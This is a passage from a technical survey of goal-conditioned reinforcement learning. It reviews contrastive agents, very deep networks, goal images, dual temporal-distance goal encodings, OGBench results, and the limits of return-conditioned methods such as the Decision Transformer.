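With complete states as input, the contrastive agent was the only one to solve the hardest task, moving an object from one bin to another with a simulated arm. It also beat the alternatives at pushing. A method that learned an explicit model of future states did better in a maze where the goal was a pair of coordinates. This fits the general pattern that predicting full future states is practical only when there are few variables to predict.

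With images as both observations and goals, contrastive learning succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts at the pushing task and at the bin task in the main comparison, but no other method made any progress on either. Adding an autoencoder to a standard agent with hindsight relabelling helped on the easiest task, but the contrastive agent still did better on every task. In a separate pushing experiment, success fell from about 75% with a fixed camera to about 35% when the camera moved with the arm and could not see the puck at the start.

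Eysenbach and colleagues also tested offline learning, adding a term to the training objective that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The benchmark has six tasks, with two sets of recordings for each of three mazes. Their agent beat all earlier methods on five of the six tasks. On the two tasks in the largest maze, it succeeded in 49% and 54% of trials, against 40% and 48% for the best competitor, which did not relabel goals.

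### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Reinforcement-learning agents that work from states usually have networks of two to five layers, far fewer than language or image models. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) made contrastive networks much deeper. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers used ten simulated tasks: three for a robot arm, four mazes for a four-legged "ant", and three tasks for a humanoid, two of them in mazes. The agents learned without demonstrations or rewards.

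Very deep networks are hard to train, so the researchers combined known remedies. The main one is the residual connection, which adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output, so each group only has to learn a correction to its input. The researchers deepened the policy and both encoders together and measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | Steps near the goal, 4 layers | Steps near the goal, 64 layers | Gain |
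|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5 times |
| Arm, hard bin-picking | 38 | 219 | 5.7 times |
| Ant, "hardest" maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 times |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 times |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 times |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 times |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | about 1,000 times |

The paper's headline figure is a gain of 2 to 50 times. The largest gains are partly due to how badly the shallow networks did. In the big humanoid maze, performance improved a thousandfold, but the agent still spent 94% of the episode away from its goal.

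Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. In the big ant maze, the jump came at 8 layers. A humanoid with 4 layers fell over or threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, the humanoid had some success with 64 layers, but it struggled at the wall and often collapsed. With 256 layers, it learned to fold forward and vault over the wall, or to sit on top and wriggle across. Performance in that maze was still improving when the encoders had 1,024 layers. The policy network stayed at 512 layers because training became unstable when it had 1,024 as well.

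Wang and colleagues investigated why depth helps. In a maze where the ant must first move away from its goal, the 4-layer critic gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's scores followed the corridor. The shallow network's training objective concerned reachability, but the network was evidently too simple to represent it, so its scores were wrong in much the same way as distances between images.

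Another experiment separated learning from exploration. One agent collected all the data, and a deep and a shallow network both learned from it without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent used a deep network, but both did badly when it used a shallow one. Deep networks therefore make better use of good data, and they also produce it, because a more capable agent reaches more places.

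The deep agent beat five other goal-conditioned methods on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, both humanoid mazes, a standard algorithm called SAC learned faster at first and ended at about the same level. Extra depth did not help SAC or the other methods that learn values from rewards, whether or not they used relabelling. In offline learning, it mostly did not help contrastive agents either, and sometimes made them much worse. Extra depth also lengthened training, from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in the U-shaped humanoid maze.

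The ten tasks provide little evidence about using images as goals. A function maps each state to the features that define the goal, such as the position of the robot or of a cube, and success means being near the target. The agent doesn't use this success test to learn, but people chose the features, as they did for the robot arm of 2017.

### Other routes to the same gains

Four papers from 2026 suggest that depth partly made up for other weaknesses. *ANCRe* (2026) repeated four of the tasks with 16 and 64 layers and concluded that standard residual networks waste much of their added depth. Its own networks learn which layers to connect and use the added depth better. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) gave the critic sequences of three actions instead of single actions. In the "hardest" ant maze, a 2-layer network of this kind did about as well as an ordinary 16-layer contrastive network.

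Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* that the contrastive objective itself damages the critic's representation of the environment. It treats a random state as a wrong answer even if that state is nearly identical to the right one, so training pushes the vectors of similar states apart. Their critic instead predicts at which future step the agent will reach the goal. With 32 layers, it clearly outperformed the 64-layer contrastive agent in 7 of 12 environments. When they made the big ant maze four times larger and retrained both agents on a billion steps, the contrastive agent succeeded in under 30% of attempts and theirs in over 80%. Their method also improves with depth and, like the contrastive critic, learns by classifying outcomes, which fits a suggestion by Wang and colleagues that deep networks work better with classification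 than with estimating values directly.

The definition of success also strongly affects what the agent learns. The first version of this method rewarded only reaching the goal region. A humanoid controlled by a 32-layer network reached it in every episode, but it lunged at full speed and then fell over, so it spent almost no time there. When Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues required 32 consecutive steps in the region, the humanoid learned to slow down and stayed for nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps.

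The contrastive objective gives an agent credit for staying at its goal, but *Arrive and Survive* (2026) reports that even the 64-layer agent often failed to stay there safely. That paper's agents also receive a one-bit signal when they fail, for instance by falling. With 8 layers, they matched or beat the 64-layer contrastive agent on every task in the comparison. Someone has to define failure, though, so these agents get some of the supervision that contrastive learning was meant to avoid.

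### What a picture can ask for

When goals are whole states or images, a person can tell the agent to reach any situation that can be recorded, without designing a reward for it. But each goal specifies only one situation. In the 50-state grid, this goal space includes all 50 single-state goals but not "holding the key", which covers 25 states.

Under the definition in *Where do goals come from?* (2014), a goal can leave irrelevant variables open, so "hold any red object" is a goal. No photograph can express it, because a picture of the gripper holding a red cup also specifies that particular cup, the grip, and the position of everything else on the table.

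Some of the unwanted detail does no harm in theory. For example, the agent's actions have no effect on clouds seen through a window. If the clouds are also independent of everything else in the scene, they multiply p(g|s,a) and p(g) by the same factor, which cancels in the critic's ratio. Details that the agent can influence do not cancel. Suppose a user wants a cup on a shelf, and the photograph also shows the arm folded to the left. One action puts the cup on the shelf with probability 0.30, but the arm ends up folded to the left in only a tenth of those cases. Another puts it there with probability 0.10, with the arm folded to the left in half of those cases. The probabilities of matching both details are 0.03 and 0.05, so the critic scores the second action higher, although the first is three times as likely to put the cup on the shelf.

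A goal image can also specify too little. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposal for testing household robots, points out that a goal image leaves open where objects outside the frame should go, and may be unable to show that one object belongs inside another. The key in the closed drawer is an example. The proposal suggests using a series of images from well-chosen angles, which would remove some of this ambiguity but also specify more irrelevant details.

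Goal images are also hard to obtain, since a user can rarely photograph the result of a job before it is done. Some recent systems use an image-editing model to generate the goal image from a photograph of the current scene, so the robot's success depends on the generated image. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026), guiding the editor with a mask of the objects' target positions raised success on a first task from 60.1% to 73.1% with one robot policy and from 13.8% to 29.2% with another.

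Masks can also replace the goal picture. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) marks the target object in the robot's current view and specifies nothing else about the goal. Two simulated arms learned about as well from masks as from the object's exact position, and much faster than from a picture of the target state. A mask can mark whichever red object is present, but a person or a detector has to identify the object first.

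## Goals described by temporal distance: dual goal representations

A photograph of a goal shows how it looks but gives a policy little information about how to reach it. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) keeps whole states as goals but changes how they are represented to the policy. It encodes a goal as the list of temporal distances to it from every other state, where the temporal distance from one state to another is the number of steps the best policy needs to get there.

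### Four rooms and a chute

Suppose an agent can move between four rooms, A, B, C and D, which lie in a row. Each step takes it to a neighbouring room, and a one-way chute also takes it from D to A in a single step. Each row of this table is the code for one goal:

| Goal | From A | From B | From C | From D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

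Goal D has the code (3, 2, 1, 0) and goal A has the code (0, 1, 2, 1). Getting from A to D takes 3 steps and getting from D to A takes 1, so no map with ordinary distances could represent these numbers. The codes depend only on what actions do, so repainting room D changes none of them, but closing the chute changes goal A's code to (0, 1, 2, 3).

An agent that knows where its actions lead can act on such a code directly. In room D with goal A, it chooses the chute to A, where the code has a 0, over moving to C, where the code has a 2. The name "dual" comes from mathematics, where an object can often be identified by its relations to all other objects.

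When outcomes depend on chance, the number of steps is no longer fixed. Park and colleagues therefore define the distance through the optimal value function V\*, with a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal:

d\*(s,g) = log_γ V\*(s,g).

If the goal is exactly three steps away and γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9³ = 0.729 and the distance is 3. If the best policy takes one step half the time and three steps otherwise, the value is 0.8145 and the distance is about 1.95, slightly less than the average of two steps.

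*Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) points out that earlier definitions for random environments broke the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct trip is never longer than a trip with a stop. Without this rule, an agent can't safely build long routes from short ones. The logarithmic definition obeys the rule because an agent can always head for a stop m first and then for the goal g. V\*(s,g) is therefore at least V\*(s,m) · V\*(m,g), and the logarithm turns this product into a sum of distances.

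### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem, on sufficiency, is that some policy given only the state and the goal's code does as well, for every state and goal, as the best policy given the goal itself. The policy constructed in the proof takes, in each state, the action that maximises the expected value of γᵈ, where d is the code's entry for the next state. Since γᵈ equals V\* by definition, this action has the highest optimal value.

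The theorem assumes exact distances and, for simplicity, discrete states and actions. The policy must also be given, or learn, where its actions lead. The result is weaker than it may sound, because the original goal state is also sufficient, and so is any code that gives each goal its own label. A sufficient code keeps everything the policy needs, but it won't necessarily be easier for a neural network to learn from.

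The second theorem is about irrelevant noise. It assumes that each hidden state of the world can produce many observations, that each observation can come from only one hidden state, and that success depends only on the hidden state. Two photographs of room D, one taken by day and one at night, then have the same code. Every policy earns the same return for both goals, so the best return is the same, and so is the distance from any starting point.

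These assumptions exclude cases such as the picture of the closed drawer, which fits two hidden states. They also rule out treating clouds that drift across a window as noise, because the model draws noise afresh at every step. A lasting cloud would have to be part of the hidden state. The representation still keeps details that the agent can influence, such as the folded arm in the photograph of the cup on the shelf, because a different arm position is a different hidden state and has a different code.

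### From a list of distances to a short vector

Nobody can list the distances from every possible camera image or robot pose. Park and colleagues instead train a value function of the form

V(s,g) = ψ(s) · φ(g),

where ψ and φ are neural networks that encode the state and the goal, as in the approximator of Schaul and colleagues. Combining φ(g) with the vector of any state gives an estimate of the value, and so of the distance, from that state. In the four rooms, ψ(s) could be a row of three zeros and a single 1 that marks the room. The vector φ(g) would then simply list the values from A, B, C and D.

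The agent learns the value function offline, from recorded data, using implicit Q-learning. This algorithm uses only recorded actions and weights its errors so that the estimates lean towards the better recorded outcomes. This weighting is the main difference from the contrastive critic, which has a similar form but estimates the average outcome of the recorded behaviour. In practice, the reward is −1 for every step before the goal, so a distance of 3 steps at γ = 0.99 corresponds to a value of about −2.97.

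The policy π(a|s,φ(g)) receives φ(g), usually 256 numbers, in place of the goal. Any offline algorithm can train the policy. The agent could also choose actions using V alone, but a separately trained policy did better on five of six tasks. The exception was a large ant maze, where acting on V directly succeeded 58% of the time and the separate policy 28%. Park and colleagues also tried a version based on the ordinary distance between two vectors, which is the same in both directions and so can't represent a trip that takes longer one way than the other. It averaged 38% over 13 tasks, compared with 42% for the inner product.

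### OGBench

Most recent work on goal encodings uses the same benchmark, *OGBench*. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built it because earlier offline benchmarks had short tasks and often tested a policy on a single goal. It has eight types of environment, 85 datasets and six reference algorithms. In the mazes, the agent controls a point, an ant or a humanoid. In other tasks, a simulated arm moves cubes, rearranges a scene of everyday objects, or presses buttons to solve a puzzle. The longest maze task takes about 3,000 steps, compared with about 400 in earlier ant mazes.

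Each goal is a complete state, and the agent aims to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. For testing, people chose five pairs of starting state and goal for each task and defined what counts as success. The score is the average success rate over the five pairs. The recordings show aimless activity, such as walking to random places or moving random cubes, so the agent often has to combine pieces of different recordings. For example, it might have to move two cubes in a row when every recording shows only one being moved.

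Park and colleagues compared their encoding with the unencoded goal and four rival encodings on 20 of these tasks. On the 13 that supply states as numbers, they repeated the comparison with three algorithms for training the policy. GCIVL learns values and then imitates the recorded actions that did better than expected. The other two were contrastive reinforcement learning and plain imitation of recorded behaviour. The averages were:

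| Tasks and algorithm | Unencoded goal | Best rival encoding | Dual encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 state tasks, GCIVL | 34% | 35% | 41% |
| 13 state tasks, contrastive | 33% | 30% | 39% |
| 13 state tasks, imitation | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| 7 image tasks, GCIVL | 38% | 16% | 30% |

With GCIVL, dual goal representations improved most over the unencoded goal in the robot arm tasks. Success rose from 52% to 89% with one cube, from 35% to 60% with two, and from 46% to 72% in the scene task. Success fell from 47% to 31% in a task where the ant dribbles a football.

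On images, the dual encoding was best or level on five of the seven tasks, but its average in the last row is lower because it scored zero on both puzzles, where the unencoded goal reached 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues traced the failure to the encoder processing the goal picture separately from the current one. A policy without an encoder stacks the two pictures before processing them, so its first layers can compare the same button in both. When they made the unencoded method process the pictures separately, it also scored zero on both puzzles.

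They also tested the noise theorem by adding random noise to the goals at test time in three environments. Agents given the dual encoding lost less performance than agents given the unencoded goal. In another experiment, they used exact distances in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches it and its neighbours. They computed the distances from 64 random boards, and the agent learned much faster and better from these numbers than from the board itself. But the agent received both the goal and its own current state in this form, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

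### Exact distances, wrong distances and random numbers

If the encoding is useful because of its temporal distances, exact distances should work better than learned ones, and wrong distances should work worse. In September 2026, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* They used five of OGBench's mazes, where a computer can find the shortest path between any two cells. They represented each goal as a list of exact path lengths from 64 or 256 landmarks and kept the rest of the training the same. These lengths are exact only for positions, because they ignore the time a simulated ant needs to turn round or regain its footing.

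Six of nine comparisons between exact and learned codes showed no distinguishable difference. Exact codes did better in two, by 6 and 20 percentage points, and learned codes did better in one, by 8 points. Each setting had two to eight training runs, so the test could have missed modest differences.

Sakib and colleagues then added noise to the exact codes in the large ant maze. In the most extreme case, the codes still ranked nearby goals almost perfectly but tended to rank distant goals in reverse order. Success fell by 6 points with GCIVL and 5 with contrastive learning, and neither drop was distinguishable from chance. Finally, they replaced the distances with random numbers, a fixed list for each cell of the maze. The results with GCIVL in that maze, including a later change to the agent's own state, were:

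| What the policy receives as the goal | Agent's state as usual | With position features added |
|---|---|---|
| unencoded goal | 16% | 71% |
| learned dual code | 32% | 84% |
| exact distances | 30% | – |
| random numbers | 32% | – |

The learned code doubles the success rate of the unencoded goal, much as Park and colleagues found, but so does labelling each cell with random numbers. In this maze, the policy seems to need little more than a distinctive label for the cell it should reach. The random label also leaves out the ant's pose at the goal, which may partly explain its advantage over the unencoded goal. Hindsight relabelling turns recorded positions all over the maze into training goals, so the network can probably learn which cell each label refers to. A random label would be useless for a cell that never appeared in training, and the experiment did not test such cells.

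The same random numbers raised success by about 40 points more when Sakib and colleagues attached them to the agent's current position instead of its goal. When attached to the position, exact distances helped less than random numbers or heavily corrupted distances. From this they developed a method that needs no map. It forms 128 random combinations of the agent's two coordinates and adds the sine and cosine of each to the observation. These 256 features raised success in the large ant maze from 32% to 84% and roughly doubled it in a humanoid maze.

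Only two of the 29 numbers in the ant's observation give its position, and neighbouring corridors can have similar coordinates but require opposite turns. The position features make such corridors easier to tell apart. Merely rescaling the coordinates lowered success to 7%, and widening the policy network had no effect. Sakib and colleagues do not establish exactly why the features help so much.

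Two further results weaken the conclusion that the quality of goal codes doesn't matter. In most of the experiments, the network received the state and the goal code side by side. When Sakib and colleagues instead used cross-attention, in which the current state determines which entries of the goal code the network reads, exact distances reached 63% and learned ones 36%. Better distances can therefore help a network that is built to use them. In one point maze, contrastive learning reached 15% to 32% with corrupted codes, compared with 43% without corruption, but there were only two runs for each level of corruption.

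The test covers mazes in which the agent receives its state as numbers. Position features did not help in the point mazes, where the coordinates already make up half of the observation, and cross-attention did not help on two manipulation tasks. The study did not corrupt a goal code for manipulation or test position features with images. The test therefore does not cover the cube and scene tasks, where, with GCIVL, the dual encoding had its largest gains over the unencoded goal.

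### Subgoals and the loss of direction

Value estimates are hard to use when the goal is far away. At γ = 0.99, a goal 300 steps away is worth 0.0490 and one 299 steps away is worth 0.0495, so a tiny error can make a step backwards look like progress. Two-level policies reduce this problem by using nearer goals. A high-level policy takes the current state and the final goal and proposes a subgoal, such as a state 25 steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. A person still chooses the final goal, and the high-level policy chooses the subgoals.

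In HIQL, a prominent offline method from 2023, the high-level policy outputs a goal encoded as a short vector instead of a complete state, because predicting every pixel or joint angle of a future state is difficult. The low-level policy receives only the current state and this vector. HIQL learns the encoding as part of its value function.

In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (January 2026), Hyeon, Park and colleagues showed that a goal encoding can predict values exactly and still lack the information needed to choose actions. In their counterexample, an agent moves one step left or right on the line of whole numbers. The value of a goal depends only on |s − g|, the distance between the agent's position s and the goal g, so an encoding that keeps this distance predicts every value exactly. But from position 5, the goals 4 and 6 both have the code 1, even though 4 requires a step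 left and 6 a step right. If both goals are equally likely, no policy that receives the code instead of the goal can choose correctly more than half the time. Encoding the signed difference s − g would solve the problem.

They call an encoding Z action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0,

where A is the optimal action, G the goal and S the state. The quantity on the left measures how much more the goal would reveal about the best action to someone who already had the state and the code. In the example it is one bit, the choice between left and right. An encoding that predicts values perfectly may still lose this bit, because goals of equal value can lie in different directions.

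The counterexample doesn't contradict the sufficiency theorem for dual codes. Its encoder takes the current state as well as the goal as input, as HIQL's does, and keeps only the goal's distance from that state. A dual code lists the goal's distances from all states, so goals 4 and 6 have different codes because their distances from position 4 are 0 and 2.

Hyeon and colleagues also prove that an encoder that sees only the goal must give every goal a different code to preserve the values from all states. They object that such a code can't discard irrelevant detail, whereas Park and colleagues prove that dual codes discard noise. The conclusions differ because the two groups define success differently, with Hyeon and colleagues counting any two distinct observations as distinct goals and Park and colleagues counting two observations of the same hidden state as the same goal.

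In a 4 × 4 grid with two cubes, where everything could be calculated exactly, success correlated much more closely with how much action information an encoding lost than with how much value information it lost. An encoding that kept only the direction to the goal, and not its distance, did well. In OGBench tasks that involve moving cubes, a low-level policy with a value-based encoding did much worse than one whose encoding had learned to predict actions, even though both were given perfect subgoals. The value function ranked the states along the route correctly, so it was not the cause of the poor performance.

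Their remedy is to train the encoder together with the low-level policy, so that it keeps the information that helps predict good recorded actions. They prove that the loss of action information shrinks to zero as this prediction approaches the best possible, provided that the recorded actions are optimal. Real recordings only approximate this condition. With this change, a two-level policy's success rate rose from 16% to 41% with three cubes and from 1% to 28% with four. With images of cubes, it rose from 5% to 53% over three training runs. Unencoded subgoals reached 23% with three cubes, which was better than the 16% from the value-based encoding. With two cubes, however, a one-level method reached 69%, compared with 42% for the improved two-level policy.

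### New encoders that report gains

Two encoders from 2026 beat the dual encoding on average, and both change how the network uses the agent's current state. *DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses cross-attention to adjust the dual vector according to the current state. With GCIVL, this raised success from 28% to 82% in the large ant maze and from 3% to 62% in a large humanoid maze. The average over the 13 state tasks rose from 41% to 55%. But with the arm, success fell from 60% to 35% for two cubes and from 72% to 59% in the scene task.

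DAGR also includes a term that directs attention to the parts of the state that differ from the goal. Removing this term made no difference in the large ant maze, where the important component was a gate that lets the network add state information gradually during training. The gain to 82% is close to the 84% that position features gave without any change to the goal vector. Sakib and colleagues found that cross-attention added little once the agent's state carried its own position code, which suggests that much of DAGR's gain has the same source as the gain from position features. Neither paper tests this directly by combining DAGR with position features.

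*MSPR* (Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2026) uses one encoder for both the state and the goal. The encoder learns to predict the next state, the return, and the next state and action on the way to a goal. MSPR averaged 67% on 12 state tasks, compared with 47% for the dual encoding and 46% for MSPR's own algorithm without the shared encoder. On the larger button puzzle it reached 93%, compared with 14% for the dual encoding. It did much worse than the dual encoding with two cubes (13% against 57%) and in the scene task (45% against 91%).

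On five image tasks, MSPR averaged 68%, the dual encoding 49% and HIQL 75%. But MSPR received three successive pictures at each step, while the other methods received one. With a single picture, it averaged 55%, so more than half of its lead over the dual encoding came from the extra pictures.

Temporal distance can also measure progress toward a goal. In *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) use video to learn a distance that can differ between going from one state to another and going back. They give more weight to recorded actions that shorten the distance to the goal. Their policy was best or tied for best on three of four main tasks and two of six further ones. In the point maze, it succeeded in only 11% of attempts, compared with 29% for simple imitation.

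These results don't contradict the scores that Park and colleagues reported, but the maze experiments weaken their explanation. In the mazes, the dual encoding beats the unencoded goal for reasons that have little to do with distance, since random labels work equally well and improving the agent's view of its own position helps far more. The explanation could still be right for the arm. DAGR and MSPR both fall well behind the dual encoding with two cubes and in the scene task, where the agent needs to know which object to move first more than it needs to know a position. Replacing the dual encoding with random labels on those two tasks would show whether the distances matter.

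## Returns as goals: the Decision Transformer and π*0.6

The goals in the previous sections were all states of the world, though designers encoded them in different ways. A goal can also be a return R, which the agent achieves with any trajectory whose rewards sum to R. A single number encodes this goal, and checking whether the agent has met it only requires adding up the rewards. *RvS* (2021), short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, treats target states and target returns as two kinds of outcome that the same sort of policy can take as input. Such a policy learns by imitating the actions that led to an outcome in recorded episodes, whether or not those actions were a good way to bring it about.

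### Rewards as commands

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed reversing the value function, so that the desired return is an input and the action is the output. The agent receives commands of the form "get this much reward within this much time". Any stretch of past behaviour fulfils some such command, so it can serve as a correct example of how to obey it, much as hindsight experience replay reuses a failed attempt to push an object. An episode of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches.

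Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a working algorithm. Their toy example shows why the command includes a time. In the starting state, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Another gives 2 but leads to a state where the only action gives −1. An agent told to obtain a return of 1 should take the first action if the command specifies one step and the second if it specifies two.

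In larger environments, a neural network learns to predict the recorded action from the state, the return that followed and the number of steps taken to reach it. When the trained agent acts, it subtracts each reward from the desired return and one step from the remaining time. This training does not favour high returns, so Srivastava and colleagues improved the agent by training it only on its best episodes and having it explore with desired returns between the average of those episodes and one standard deviation above it.

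The method beat two standard algorithms in a game based on Doom, did worse than one of them in a simulated moon landing, and was much slower than its rivals at learning to balance a double pendulum. It did better than they did when the researchers withheld all reward until the last step of an episode. A single agent trained on the moon landing could also follow a range of commands, with a correlation of about 0.98 between the return requested and the average return obtained. When the command was one more input beside the state, results varied widely from run to run, so the researchers let it scale the network's internal signals, which strengthened its effect on the output.

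### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the same principle to offline learning with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action from a sequence of the form

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. If an episode has rewards of 0, 3, 0 and 2, its returns-to-go are 5, 5, 2 and 2. These numbers are known for every recorded episode, so training is ordinary supervised learning. The network sees the most recent steps, usually 30 of them in the Atari games, and adjusts its parameters to make its prediction of each action closer to the recorded one. It learns no value function and uses no discount factor.

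To use the trained network, a person chooses a target return, such as an expert's. The network produces an action from the target and the first state. The program then subtracts the resulting reward from the target, adds the new target and the new state to the sequence, and runs the network again to get the next action. The goal for the whole episode stays the same, but it is encoded as the return still to be earned, so the agent doesn't have to track the reward it has already collected.

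Chen and colleagues illustrate the method by finding the shortest path through a network of nodes, where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its destination. They trained a model only on random walks. At each node, they then set its target to the highest return it predicted was possible from there, and it produced shortest paths.

They also compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then a leading offline method, and with plain imitation. For each of the four Atari games, the training data was 1% of an earlier agent's experience. In the table, a score of 100 matches a professional player in the games and an expert policy in the simulated walking and running tasks.

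| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 268 | 211 | 139 |
| Qbert | 15 | 104 | 17 |
| Pong | 106 | 112 | 85 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Walking and running, average of nine datasets | 75 | 64 | 46 |

These were strong results in 2021 for such a simple method, although the Breakout score varied greatly across its three training runs. Chen and colleagues also tested how much of the success came just from picking out good episodes. On three of the walking and running datasets, imitating only the best 10% of the data scored 62.5 on average, compared with 61.4 for the Decision Transformer. On those tasks, the target return may therefore have worked mainly as a filter for good episodes, though it avoids having to try different percentages of the data to find the best one.

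### Luck in the record

Suppose an agent's records contain two actions, each taken half of the time. The safe action always gives a return of 5. The gamble gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, so its average return is 1. Every episode with a return of 10 is a gamble that won. A policy that imitates those episodes will therefore always gamble, and its average return will be 1.

More data would not help. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy takes action a with probability

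π(a|s,R) = β(a|s) · P(R|s,a) / P(R|s),

where β(a|s) is how often the recorded behaviour takes the action. For the gamble and a target of 10, this is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The formula asks how likely it is that the agent gambled, given that it got 10. A good decision depends on how likely the agent is to get 10, given that it gambles.

A user who knew the odds could ask for 5, and the policy would then always take the safe action. But a sensible target isn't always enough. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a game with one safe action and two gambles. The safe action always pays 1. One of the gambles also pays 1 with a probability of 50%, but otherwise loses so much that it averages −2.5. If the records contain all three actions equally often, a third of the episodes with return 1 are lucky gambles. A policy with a target of 1 therefore gambles a third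 of the time and averages −0.17.

In some cases, no target return makes the policy reliably choose the best action. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the only possible returns are 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. Suppose a good action wins 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the records, and a bad action wins 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Good and bad actions then account for equal numbers of wins, so a policy with a target of 1 chooses between them at random and wins half of the time instead of 90%. A target of 0 is worse because it nearly always produces the bad action.

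Schmidhuber had anticipated this difficulty in 2019 and suggested using expected rewards as commands when outcomes depend on chance. Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledged it but saw no sign that it had hurt their agents, perhaps because an agent can often recover from one unlucky step by reacting to the next state.

Goals that are positions or whole states have the same problem when hindsight relabelling supplies the training data. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier take an arbitrary finite environment and add one action, which sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabelling makes the state where the agent landed the goal, so every jump counts as a success. They prove that hindsight experience replay then overestimates the value of jumping for every goal, and in their experiment on a 50-state grid, the agent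 learned to jump every time. A jump in that grid would reach a particular state 2% of the time. But if goals were drawn uniformly and each original step had four relabelled copies, about 80% of the jumps in the training data for that goal would be successes.

The error comes from letting the outcome determine which goal the agent trains on. Kaelbling's all-goals updating avoids this because it also counts each jump as a miss for the 49 states where the agent did not land. *USHER* (2022) instead keeps relabelling and reweights the samples to cancel the bias, which raised success rates in several environments with random outcomes.

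Blier and Ollivier also prove that relabelling has no such bias in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. An action that led somewhere once will always lead there, so the result doesn't depend on luck. This helps explain why the method worked so well for the simulated robot arm.

### When a target return is enough

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a similar result for returns, with three conditions. The target must occur in the records with a probability of at least α from every starting state. At each step, the chance of an unexpected reward or next state must be at most ε. And the target must fall by exactly the reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and episodes last H steps, the policy's average return then falls short of the target by at most

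ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

For episodes of 10 steps with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the recorded episodes reach the target (α = 0.01), the bound rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing. Without randomness the shortfall is zero, so a policy given the best attainable return as its target is optimal, provided that return appears in the data.

A high enough return may hardly ever appear in the data. In another of their examples, the only randomness is in the recorded behaviour, which seldom includes the most rewarding action. Fewer than one in 10 billion 20-step episodes then have a return high enough to reveal the right first move. An algorithm that learns values from single steps doesn't need a whole episode of useful steps, as long as each one appears somewhere in the data.

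The same weakness prevents these policies from combining parts of different trajectories, which is called stitching. Suppose that all recorded episodes from room A end with a return of 0. Half of them go through room B and take a wrong action there. Other episodes start elsewhere, go through B, take the right action there and end with a return of 1. A value-learning agent would learn that the right action in B leads to a return of 1, so B is worth reaching. A return-conditioned policy in A has no example of a return of 1 to imitate. Choosing a new target in each room, as in the shortest-path example, helps only partly, because the best recorded return from A is 0 and only half of the episodes with that return go to B.

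Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a point had to get round a wall. In the easier version, a simple return-conditioned network did almost as well as algorithms that learn values, because copying the usual behaviour took it to a place from which recorded episodes had reached the goal. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it takes the history into account, and no recorded episode with that history had turned towards the goal. When the researchers added episodes that started in the same place but went the wrong way, the simple network failed too. Value-learning methods also did much better in ant mazes, where the agent has to combine pieces of aimless runs. Return conditioning was competitive on a pen-handling task that had only 25 human demonstrations, but good ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls stitching "the central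 limitation" of the approach.

### Removing luck from the target

Paster and colleagues worked out which goals an imitating policy can reliably achieve. For any outcome that occurs in the data, they prove that the policy can do so exactly when knowing the outcome does not change the probabilities of what the environment does next:

p(sₜ | history) = p(sₜ | history, outcome).

A return of 10 fails this test because the gamble wins in every episode with that return, instead of one time in ten. "The agent gambled" passes because it doesn't change the odds.

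The paper's method, ESPER, therefore replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. In the first example, all gambles would form one group with an average return of 1, and all safe choices would form another with an average of 5. The highest target is then 5, which leads to the safe action.

In larger problems, ESPER has to learn the groups. One network assigns episodes to groups, and a second learns to predict the next state from the history and the group. The first network changes its assignments to make the group useless for this prediction, which removes information about luck. It also keeps the group useful for predicting the agent's actions, because otherwise it could put all episodes in one group. A third network then learns each group's average return, and a Decision Transformer trains on these averages.

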